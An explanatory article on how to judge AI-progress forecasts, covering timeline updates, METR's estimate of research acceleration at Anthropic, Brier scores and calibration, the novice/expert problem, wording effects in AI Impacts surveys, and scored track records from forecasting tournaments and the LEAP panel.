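# How to judge the reliability of forecasts about AI progress

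## What an AI forecast says and why outsiders struggle to check it

An AI forecast is a statement about what artificial intelligence will be able to do and when, or how it will affect the economy and society. Researchers, company leaders and professional forecasters all publish forecasts, and their answers to similar questions can differ by decades. Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do most or all intellectual work about as well as people, though definitions differ. Governments, employers and voters have to decide how much weight to give these forecasts, but few of them could redo the work behind a forecast.

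A forecast from November 2026 illustrates the difficulty. The AI Futures Project is a research group that publishes timeline forecasts, which predict when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. This milestone is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than employ the best human researchers in the world and have no AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

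A reader without training can confirm a fair amount of this. The date, the definitions, the group's earlier numbers and part of the arithmetic are public. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The biggest influence on the new forecast was a study of the AI company Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that test scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR also guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Four fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives roughly the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that Lifland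 and colleagues used.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

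Even with full publication, a lay reader would still have had to judge whether faster AI research leads to AI that outdoes experts in every other field. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that METR's findings have no bearing on that step, because progress in other fields may depend on data that companies cannot easily collect. The commentator Zvi, reacting to the same study in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, accepted the general direction of the update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

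### Kinds of forecast and how people make them

There are several kinds of AI forecast. Capability forecasts are about what a system will be able to do. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for instance, panelists estimated how long a software task, measured in human working time, AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. Date forecasts are about when AI will reach a given ability. The panel's median expert named 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. Forecasts of economic or social effects are about what happens to people once the technology exists, such as whether by 2040 AI will rank in importance with electricity or with agriculture. Risk forecasts are about harm. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Paul Christiano, an OpenAI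 board member speaking in a personal capacity, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months there would be a disaster with very many deaths, or the overthrow of the government.

Evidence for one of these claims may do little to support another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates capability from deployment and from the transformation of society, because a company can own a capable system long before other firms have reorganised their work around it. In one survey it cites, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task came 69 years before the median date for the full automation of labor. A risk forecast also needs premises about how the systems would behave and how well people would contain them, so a reader can accept that AI will soon write most software and still have no view on whether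 it will take power from people.

People arrive at these claims in several ways. Expert surveys collect many researchers' answers to the same question and usually report the median, or middle answer. Forecasting panels repeatedly collect forecasts from a chosen group, which often includes superforecasters (generalists who have been accurate in forecasting tournaments). On prediction markets, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a rough probability. Computing-power models start from an estimate of how much computation a given ability requires, then use trends in chips and investment to project when developers will have that much.

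Trend extrapolation continues a measured curve, so it needs no theory of what an ability requires, but the result depends heavily on the choice of curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several candidate curves to past data and compared how well each predicted data not used in the fitting. A scenario describes one possible path in detail. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* (2025) one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped that draft and started over. The year in the title was the one they thought most likely for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later, a difference that many readers missed.

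Company leaders mostly offer short statements. At Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry was six to 12 months away from AI that handles most software engineering from start to finish, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). It can be hard to tell exactly what such statements predict. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to infer what Anthropic's "powerful AI" would be able to do before assessing the company's prediction of it. AI is the newest source of forecasts. A language model receives a question, searches for relevant news and past cases, and returns a probability. Its operators may average several runs.

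Many forecasters combine these methods and use judgement to fill the gaps between them. The November forecast combined several extrapolations, some based on employees' estimates of their own productivity, with a computer model whose settings the group filtered to match METR's findings. Such a model can itself depend on judgement. An earlier version used METR's measurements of task length to predict when AI would replace a company's programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that nobody knows what task length would correspond to that point, or whether any finite length would.

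### Probabilities, calibration and the Brier score

If a forecaster gives an event a 70 percent chance and it does not happen, that alone does not make the forecast wrong, because it allowed a 30 percent chance of that outcome. Outsiders can test a collection of forecasts for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 percent chance, about seven in ten of them happen.

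The Brier score puts a number on each forecast. Subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the stated probability, and square the result:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 0.9 probability, another gives it 0.6, and it happens. The first scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the second (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If the event had not happened, they would have scored 0.81 and 0.36, because squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Anyone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25, so a forecaster with real knowledge of yes-or-no questions should score below that.

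Averaged over many questions, the score also reflects how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, which calibration does not measure. If it rains on 50 of 100 days, a forecaster who says 50 percent every morning is perfectly calibrated but useless, with an average score of 0.25. A second forecaster says 90 percent on 50 of the days, 45 of which turn out wet, and 10 percent on the other 50, five of which turn out wet. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but has a better average score of 0.09.

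People can learn very little about the quality of a forecast from a single outcome. If the event's real chance in the earlier example was 0.6, the forecaster who said 0.6 was exactly right. But the event still happens six times in ten, and then the forecaster who said 0.9 gets the better score. The averages come out in the right order only over a long run of similar questions, at 0.33 for the overconfident forecaster and 0.24 for the accurate one. When 2028 begins, people may know whether AI has overtaken top experts at virtually everything, but they won't be able to tell from that alone whether 35 or 65 percent was the better forecast.

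Outcomes that a forecaster had nearly ruled out are more informative. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. If METR's estimate is right, that forecast has a Brier score above 0.92. Lifland and colleagues responded by looking for what was wrong with the model. Most long-range AI forecasts, however, have no outcome yet, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

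### The novice and the rival experts

Without a long run of scores, a lay reader has to decide which forecasters to trust. This is hard because, as Sarma and colleagues observe, people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often disagree sharply about AI timelines. The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out the standard version of the general problem in *Experts* (2001). A novice hears two apparent experts contradict each other and has no opinions on the subject, or none firm enough to settle the dispute. Goldman asked whether the novice can have good reason to trust one over the other while remaining a novice. He thought this was sometimes possible, although some philosophers had described such trust as necessarily blind. He named five kinds of evidence a novice could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise,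 their interests and biases, and their track records.

Outsiders often struggle to judge the arguments for a forecast because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. For example, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on work inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing far shorter tasks than forecasts based on test scores imply. Judging whether tidy test tasks or messy office work is the better guide to AI in 2027 takes technical knowledge. A novice can still watch how the two sides respond to each other. If one side answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, that is some evidence that the first side knows more, though it is inconclusive. A quick, smooth reply is much weaker evidence, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give one too.

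Agreement among experts adds weight only to the extent that they did not simply adopt one another's views. Degrees, appointments and the opinions of third parties are also used to judge expertise, but Goldman distinguishes having a reputation as an expert from being one, which requires many true beliefs and the skill to use them to answer new questions. An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38 percent of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder for an outsider to see.

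Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. In 2001, for example, few people could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will be able to tell. If someone is repeatedly right about questions like this, and the questions have too many possible answers for lucky guessing, a novice can conclude that the person must know something others don't, without learning any astronomy. But novices seldom have these records, and Goldman's overall conclusion about the problem was mixed.

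Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replied that the five signs are the right ones but that a novice cannot apply them without expertise. In a lasting dispute, both sides have people with excellent credentials, and each accuses the other of bias. To judge whether scientists agree because they rely on each other too much, a novice has to know how much they ought to rely on each other in that field. Even success can be ambiguous. If new brake pads work well, the mechanic can fit brake pads, but the old ones may not have needed replacing. Levy says that in practice people use the signs to extend trust they already have, from a university to its professors or from a newspaper to the experts it quotes. If they start out trusting the wrong institutions, using the signs this way will mislead them further.

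Much of this fits the November forecast. A reader who accepts METR's figures is trusting METR, and to some degree Anthropic, because the reader can't see the evidence. As with the brake pads, we may also never learn whether the 2027 prediction would have come true, because the condition attached to it fails if companies slow down. On track records, though, Levy seems too pessimistic. He argues that wherever a record is easy to read, people have already read it and settled the dispute. But disputes about AI timelines can last simply because the dates have not arrived. Where forecasters have committed themselves to public, datable events, a novice can check the forecasts mainly by waiting, with little expertise.

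### Credibility and reliability

This disagreement involves a distinction between credibility and reliability. A forecast is credible to the extent that people are inclined to believe it. It is reliable to the extent that forecasts by the same method or person tend to be right, which for probabilities means that they score well over many questions. A sign of credibility deserves attention only if it goes along with reliability, and someone has to investigate empirically whether it does.

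A scenario with named months and a chain of causes is easier to believe than a bare date, but every added event is one more thing that has to happen. If ten steps each have a 90 percent chance, given the steps before them, the whole sequence has about a 35 percent chance. Secrecy can make a forecast less convincing without making it less accurate, as when Anthropic's redactions took away outsiders' grounds for believing METR's estimate.

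A forecaster's reputation can mislead too. Leading scientists proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name, hoping for significant advances within a single summer. In the following decade Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no standing in AI, argued that the field was heading for trouble. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) judged that the Dartmouth predictions should have been more reliable than Dreyfus's by every reasonable measure, but that his turned out to be more reliable. Two famous cases can't show that credentials are worthless, however, and most outsiders who say a field is mistaken don't become famous for being right.

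## Whether the forecast can be checked

A forecast can be checked only if it names an event, gives a date or a probability for it (preferably both), and comes with resolution criteria, the written rule for deciding whether the forecast came true. A reader can look for these in a few minutes without knowing much about AI. They don't make a forecast accurate, but without them no outcome clearly counts against the forecaster, who then can't build the track record that Goldman valued most.

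### From a vague claim to a checkable one

In the claim that AI will transform science by 2030, "by 2030" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. "Transform" is harder to interpret, because it might mean that discoveries come faster or that AI takes over work that scientists used to do, and these call for different evidence. If the forecaster means that AI will take over scientists' work by the end of 2030, one visible sign would be AI supplying the ideas. The claim could then be that AI will have proposed the main hypothesis in at least half of the research articles that the journal *Nature* publishes in 2030.

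Someone still has to find out where the hypotheses came from. Authors rarely explain this in their articles, and a scientist who developed an idea over weeks of talking to a chatbot may not know. A workable rule would rely on what authors report. Two scientists with no stake in the answer would read 200 randomly chosen articles and count those whose authors credit an AI system with the hypothesis. A third would settle disagreements. If *Nature* closes or stops printing such credits, the question is void. Once the forecaster adds a probability, say 30 percent, anyone can score the forecast in 2031.

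However, the forecast is now about what authors in one journal disclose rather than about science. It could come true even if discovery went no faster than before, and it could fail in a year when AI systems cured several diseases by testing hypotheses that people thought of. A forecaster could, without contradiction, give the original claim a 90 percent chance and the final version 30 percent. Unless the forecaster accepts the final version in advance, a miss is easy to explain away.

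Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* handles this trade-off well. The author picked tasks from their own work, such as moving an article from Google Docs to two websites. They estimated a 10 percent chance that AI could do that whole task by the end of 2026, though slowly, and a 50 percent chance by mid-2028. A task counts as complete when the author would want to use the result. That rule depends on one person's taste, but readers know it is the author's. The author also warns that these dates are not predictions of job loss.

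Forecasts about scenarios are much harder to settle. According to *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes every software engineer and independently develops new cancer cures. If AI outcompeted the engineers but didn't develop the cures, it isn't obvious whether the scenario would count as having happened. One commenter who checked the underlying report argued that the institute had misreported the responses to this question.

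### How far wording moves the answer

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its surveys are among the most quoted sources of predicted dates for AGI and probabilities of human extinction. According to its *FAQ*, the project writes to every author it can reach from a set of leading AI conferences and journals, keeps the invitation vague and pays people to take part. Before the survey opens, test respondents talk through what they think each question means. The project then randomly assigns versions of the questions to participants, so the surveys are also a large experiment in which comparable groups answer different wordings.

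One version concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Participants are asked to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people adopt. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi called this a very high bar because it covers physical as well as intellectual tasks and requires machines to be both better and cheaper. In the other version, which follows questions about particular occupations, participants estimate when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts calls this full automation of labor.

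In the 2023 survey, the median date, meaning the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance, was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. This is the 69-year gap mentioned earlier, even though the two sound like nearly the same event. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation could not be automated. According to the writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, Grace herself described them as two ways of asking one question.

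| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI barely changed, while the date for full automation moved 26 years later. This suggests that the respondents did not have a firm view of one underlying event.

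The survey's wording doesn't support Sarma and colleagues' claim that full automation takes longer because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. Participants had to say when such machines "could be built", not when employers would use them, although some may have considered adoption anyway. Alexander's explanation seems better. Many respondents had spent their careers on things like computer vision or robot arms and might never have considered the question in these terms, so they formed an opinion on the spot, and small changes in wording changed it a lot. If so, the gap of several decades shows how unsure researchers are of either date. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends merging the two sets of answers into one forecast and showing the spread of individual responses, which a single headline year hides.

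The form of the answer also affects the forecast. AI Impacts asks some participants for the years by which an event has a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening, and asks others how likely the event is within a given number of years. Each participant uses the same form throughout. When the 2016 survey asked about AI classifying images, respondents asked for a year put the even chance at 2020, while those asked for a probability gave 50 percent for 2026, as Alexander reports. If respondents had settled forecasts, both forms would have produced the same date. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing can shift dates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

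The method of combining answers also affects the forecast. The surveyors fit a probability curve to each person's answers and merge the curves, which in 2016 gave a date of 2138 for full automation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) also lists the median individual response, which was 100 years, or 2116.

The most recent figures come from the December 2024 survey, whose results AI Impacts posted in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation. The surveyors say they do not know why the two dates remain so far apart. They wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10 percent, then removed people they had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented,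 because those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts uses to compile its list. The answers are also two years old, so they don't reflect researchers' views of the progress in 2025 and 2026.

Some of the surveys' narrower questions are easier to check, including those on mathematics, where AI reached the milestones far earlier than the median forecasts. But a short description can still be ambiguous. One milestone was playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professionals, including a former champion of that tournament, and three judges later ruled that this met the milestone. Researchers in the 2022 survey nevertheless expected it to be met in 2027. They may not have heard of Pluribus, or they may have interpreted the milestone more strictly, but the wording doesn't show which.

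### Why platform dates and survey dates don't line up

Forecasting platforms have to specify what would make a forecast correct, because they score their users. On Metaculus, where thousands of people make forecasts, the two most popular AGI questions used lists of tests when Alexander described them. The easier question required an AI to pass the SAT (an American college entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one required it to assemble a Lego set, pass job interviews for programmers and answer questions at expert level in every field. Both also required it to explain its choices and pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person.

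A system could do all of this and still be unable to run a farm or nurse a patient, so the test is much easier to meet than HLMI. Sarma and colleagues put the Metaculus median for AGI at about 2033 in early 2026, down from about 2070 in 2020, and argue that narrow criteria probably make platform dates earlier than survey dates. Comparing 2033 with 2042 reveals little about who is more optimistic, because the targets and forecasters differ and the Metaculus users answered more than a year later. A specific test can also make a date later. An AI that could do all office work but had no robot hand good enough for the Lego task would not meet the harder question's criteria.

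Forecasts may not be comparable even when they use the same name for their target. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the median respondent expected an even chance of it around 2040 to 2050. Their HLMI only had to do *most* professions as well as a *typical* person. Respondents to the newest AI Impacts survey gave a similar date, 2042, for something far more demanding, so opinion had changed considerably. The definitions are easy to confuse, and Sarma and colleagues themselves attach the older one to the AI Impacts question in one passage.

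Charts can hide the same problem. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* places Metaculus and more than a dozen individual forecasters on a single scale, but the chart's title refers to all cognitive labor while its caption refers to most of it. The last few jobs could easily take longer to automate than the rest, so a reader should check each date against the forecaster's own definition. The chart is safer to use for seeing whether one forecaster's date has changed, as long as that forecaster is still using the same definition.

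Another way to make AGI forecasts checkable is to define AGI by a test score. Sarma and colleagues describe a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and others that divides human cognition into ten areas, including reasoning and memory, and compares AI with a well-educated adult in each. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. A forecaster could then predict when an AI will reach a score of, say, 95 percent. But this definition leaves out work, so the score would not settle a disagreement about jobs.

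### Capability, deployment and social change

Many forecasts that seem to conflict are about different stages of AI progress. Sarma and colleagues separate three. Capability begins when the first system has the ability, deployment when it is widely used in products and everyday work, and social change when it has measurable effects on things like productivity, employment or national security. In their example, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 can both be right.

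The time between stages is uncertain. American factories first adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. ChatGPT, by contrast, reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable AI might help speed up its own adoption. A forecaster who moves from "the system will exist in 2028" to "unemployment will soar in 2029" has made a second forecast, about the gap, and the reader should look for separate reasons to believe it.

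The stage also determines who can check a forecast. Anyone can follow employment in official statistics, though it may be hard to show that AI caused a change. Surveys of workers can settle forecasts about use. For example, Portfolio.hu reports that experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10 percent. Most AGI dates are forecasts of when an ability will first appear, which is the hardest stage for outsiders to confirm. An ability may first appear in private, and good results on controlled tests don't guarantee the broad ability that people care about.

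Sorting forecasts this way can prevent harmful confusion. RAND, the research organization where Sarma works, ran wargames in 2024 in which participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Sorting does not remove every disagreement, however. Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project, for instance, disagree about capability itself.

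### When the thing that can be scored isn't the thing that matters

A preference for checkable forecasts can push forecasters toward trivial targets. They are usually tempted by benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for comparing AI models, because names, numbers and regular results make it easy to write a resolution rule. But Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of release, after which the scores can no longer measure progress. Test questions also leak into training data, and developers work to raise the scores they will be judged on, so a forecaster can predict a score correctly and still misjudge the ability it was supposed to represent.

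AI can reach a forecast score earlier than expected. FrontierMath is a collection of problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 24 percent on it at the end of 2024, already above the median forecast for the end of 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published these answers, new results suggested that they were far too low. These misses are evidence about the forecasters' accuracy, but they don't establish how close AI is to doing a mathematician's or a programmer's whole job.

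Even a numerical target needs a rule for how the result will be measured. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* compared predictions with results on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, but its figure for the leading model covered only five of the seven tasks and was read off a graph by eye. A figure like that is good enough for a progress update, but not for deciding a close bet.

The best reply to the objection is to score several indicators instead of one. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews an earlier survey that forecast both benchmarks and other measures for 2025. The combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Someone who checked only the benchmarks would have concluded that the forecasters understood the year well, and would have missed their errors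 about business and politics. The indicators are also hard to distort in the same way, because training a model for a test does not by itself make customers pay for it.

An indicator can test a long-range forecast only if the forecaster can say how the two are related. Lifland and colleagues could not say what task length would mean that AI can replace a company's programmers, so a correct forecast of task length would leave their main prediction largely untested. Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating in advance which results would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues argue that people who expect AGI to take a long time would need to revise their assumptions if AI completed software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automated more than half of AI research. Readers can ask any forecaster which results would move their predicted date earlier or later.

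## What a track record shows

Forecasters have attached dates to enough predictions about AI for outsiders to start checking them, and several groups have published scores. A score means little unless the reader knows how many questions it covers, how well a simple rule would have done on them, who chose them, and whether the errors tend to go in one direction.

### How to read a record

A short track record can easily make the worse forecaster look better. In the earlier example, two forecasters say 0.6 and 0.9 when the real chance is 0.6. After ten such events, the overconfident forecaster will have the better average Brier score about one time in six. After 40 events, this happens less than 2 percent of the time.

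These odds assume that the events are unrelated, which is rarely true in AI. One strong new model can raise the scores on a dozen benchmarks. A forecaster who didn't expect it will be wrong about all of them for the same reason, so the twelve misses are closer to one mistake than to twelve.

Some questions are much easier than others. In a desert, someone who forecasts dry weather every morning will have an excellent Brier score. An AI forecaster who can't beat simple rules, such as predicting that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue, has added little. People who grade their own forecasts can also favor the ones that went well without meaning to mislead anybody. A record is more reliable when somebody else wrote the questions and published them before anyone knew the answers.

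An average can also hide errors that cancel out. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analyzed 69 resolved questions that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. The Metaculus forecasts leaned neither high nor low overall, but they were too low for progress on benchmarks and too high for growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They were only slightly better than chance, averaging 0.70 on a scale where higher is better and an even spread over all the possible answers scores zero. Forecasts on comparable questions across the whole site averaged 2.17. Prieto suggested that AI questions may be harder, or that they attracted less careful work despite the prize money.

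### The study of 95 predictions

For years, the best-known evidence about AI forecasters came from predictions, most of which could not yet be checked. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 statements about AI going back to 1950, 95 of which gave some date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the predictor gave a range. They then compared 62 predictions they took to be from experts with 33 from non-experts. About a third of the expert predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions, and graphs of the two groups looked almost identical. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing of value in estimating AI timelines.

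Four years later, Katja Grace discovered that Armstrong and Sotala had not actually compared experts with non-experts. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. It had a column for "expert authority", which marked the predictions that rested on an expert's unexplained judgment, and exactly 62 predictions were marked. An AI researcher who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, while an outsider who relied on a researcher's opinion counted as an expert. Ray Kurzweil and at least four other people appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

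Armstrong then repeated the count by field. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54 percent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Half of the predictions from that last group were more than 75 years ahead. The data are sparse, but the groups' predictions appear to differ.

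Few of the predicted dates had arrived, so this doesn't show that the AGI researchers were more accurate. It may only reflect who enters the field. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) argues that optimists are more likely to become experts, and guesses that choosing predictors from such a group could make the median date about two decades earlier.

The original claim has outlived its correction. Sarma and colleagues repeated it in 2026, in a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and people fact-checked. A reader who meets the claim today should disregard it, but several of the study's other findings don't depend on the faulty column:

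- The predictions disagree widely. Gaps of 50 years are common, so many of the predictions must be far off whichever turns out to be right.
- Predictors did not generally expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, as a popular theory held. Only 12 of the 55 whose life expectancy could be estimated named a date within five years of it.
- There is weak evidence of a habit of placing AI about 20 years away. However one labels the predictors, 34 of the 95 dates were 16 to 25 years ahead, and the 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern.

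Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical argument also still holds. People get good at judgments when they quickly find out whether they were right, and someone who predicts AGI in 30 years gets no such feedback. Forecasting tournament organizers try to provide it by including questions that can be answered sooner.

### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, roughly half superforecasters and half experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants made and discussed forecasts in four stages, with incentives to be accurate and to write rationales that made others more accurate. The organizers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who were more accurate on short-range questions tended to hold particular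 views about the long run.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the participants' forecasts on the 38 of the 172 questions that had known outcomes by September 2025. The most striking miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and domain experts 8.6 percent.

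Participants had also forecast results on three benchmarks, covering competition mathematics, general knowledge and the comprehension of long texts. Across these and the Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent. If the four forecasts are treated as yes-or-no questions, the average Brier scores are about 0.82 for superforecasters and 0.58 for experts. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25.

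The experts did better on the four AI questions, but across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, and there they were less accurate than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. The experts may have done better on AI because they knew more about it. Or specialists may generally be optimistic about their own field, and in AI that optimism happened to be right. The four AI questions are too few and too closely related to show which explanation is correct.

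Individual participants in both groups clearly beat a sample of the educated public, but they didn't beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extrapolating current trends. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat trend extrapolation. An outsider therefore has good reason to prefer a panel's median to one impressive panelist's forecast, and to compare either with an extrapolation of past data.

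### LEAP and Todd's scorecard

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), collects forecasts about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The public predicted less progress than the experts in 71 percent of comparisons, as *Introducing LEAP* reports. Within the expert group, forecasts barely differed by profession. Only 32 of 408 comparisons were statistically significant, not far from what chance would produce, so a reader gains little by preferring the panel's economists to its computer scientists.

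Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, used its questions and several others to score the past 18 months of forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were also mostly too low. The table combines Todd's figures with those on the panel's own pages.

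| Question | Group forecast | Todd's forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard problems), end of 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 23% | 33% or 53% around the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes with 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
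| Annualized AI company revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $225 billion for leading developers | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |

The panel's pages support the general picture, but some details need care. Only 23 percent of LEAP's experts and 6 percent of the public expected AI to get close to the maximum score on FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that the test was updated in June 2026, after they had answered, to address errors in 42 percent of the problems. The update makes earlier and later scores harder to compare, but it is unlikely to account for most of the gap between 32 and 94 percent.

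Todd puts the record on LiveCodeBench Pro, the set of hard programming problems mentioned earlier, at 53 percent at the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reported 33 percent for a model released around the time the survey closed. A commenter on the institute's page says the hard subset had only 15 problems. If so, the two scores represent eight and five correct answers, and each additional correct answer adds nearly seven points. The forecasts were too low on either figure, but the exact size of the error isn't very informative.

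For task length, Todd writes that most people expected three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI had reached this in April. The Forecasting Research Institute dates METR's measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes to May 8, a few days before the survey closed. That result exceeded the public's median forecast but had not yet exceeded the experts' or superforecasters'. Their forecasts were probably also too low, since nearly eight months of the year remained.

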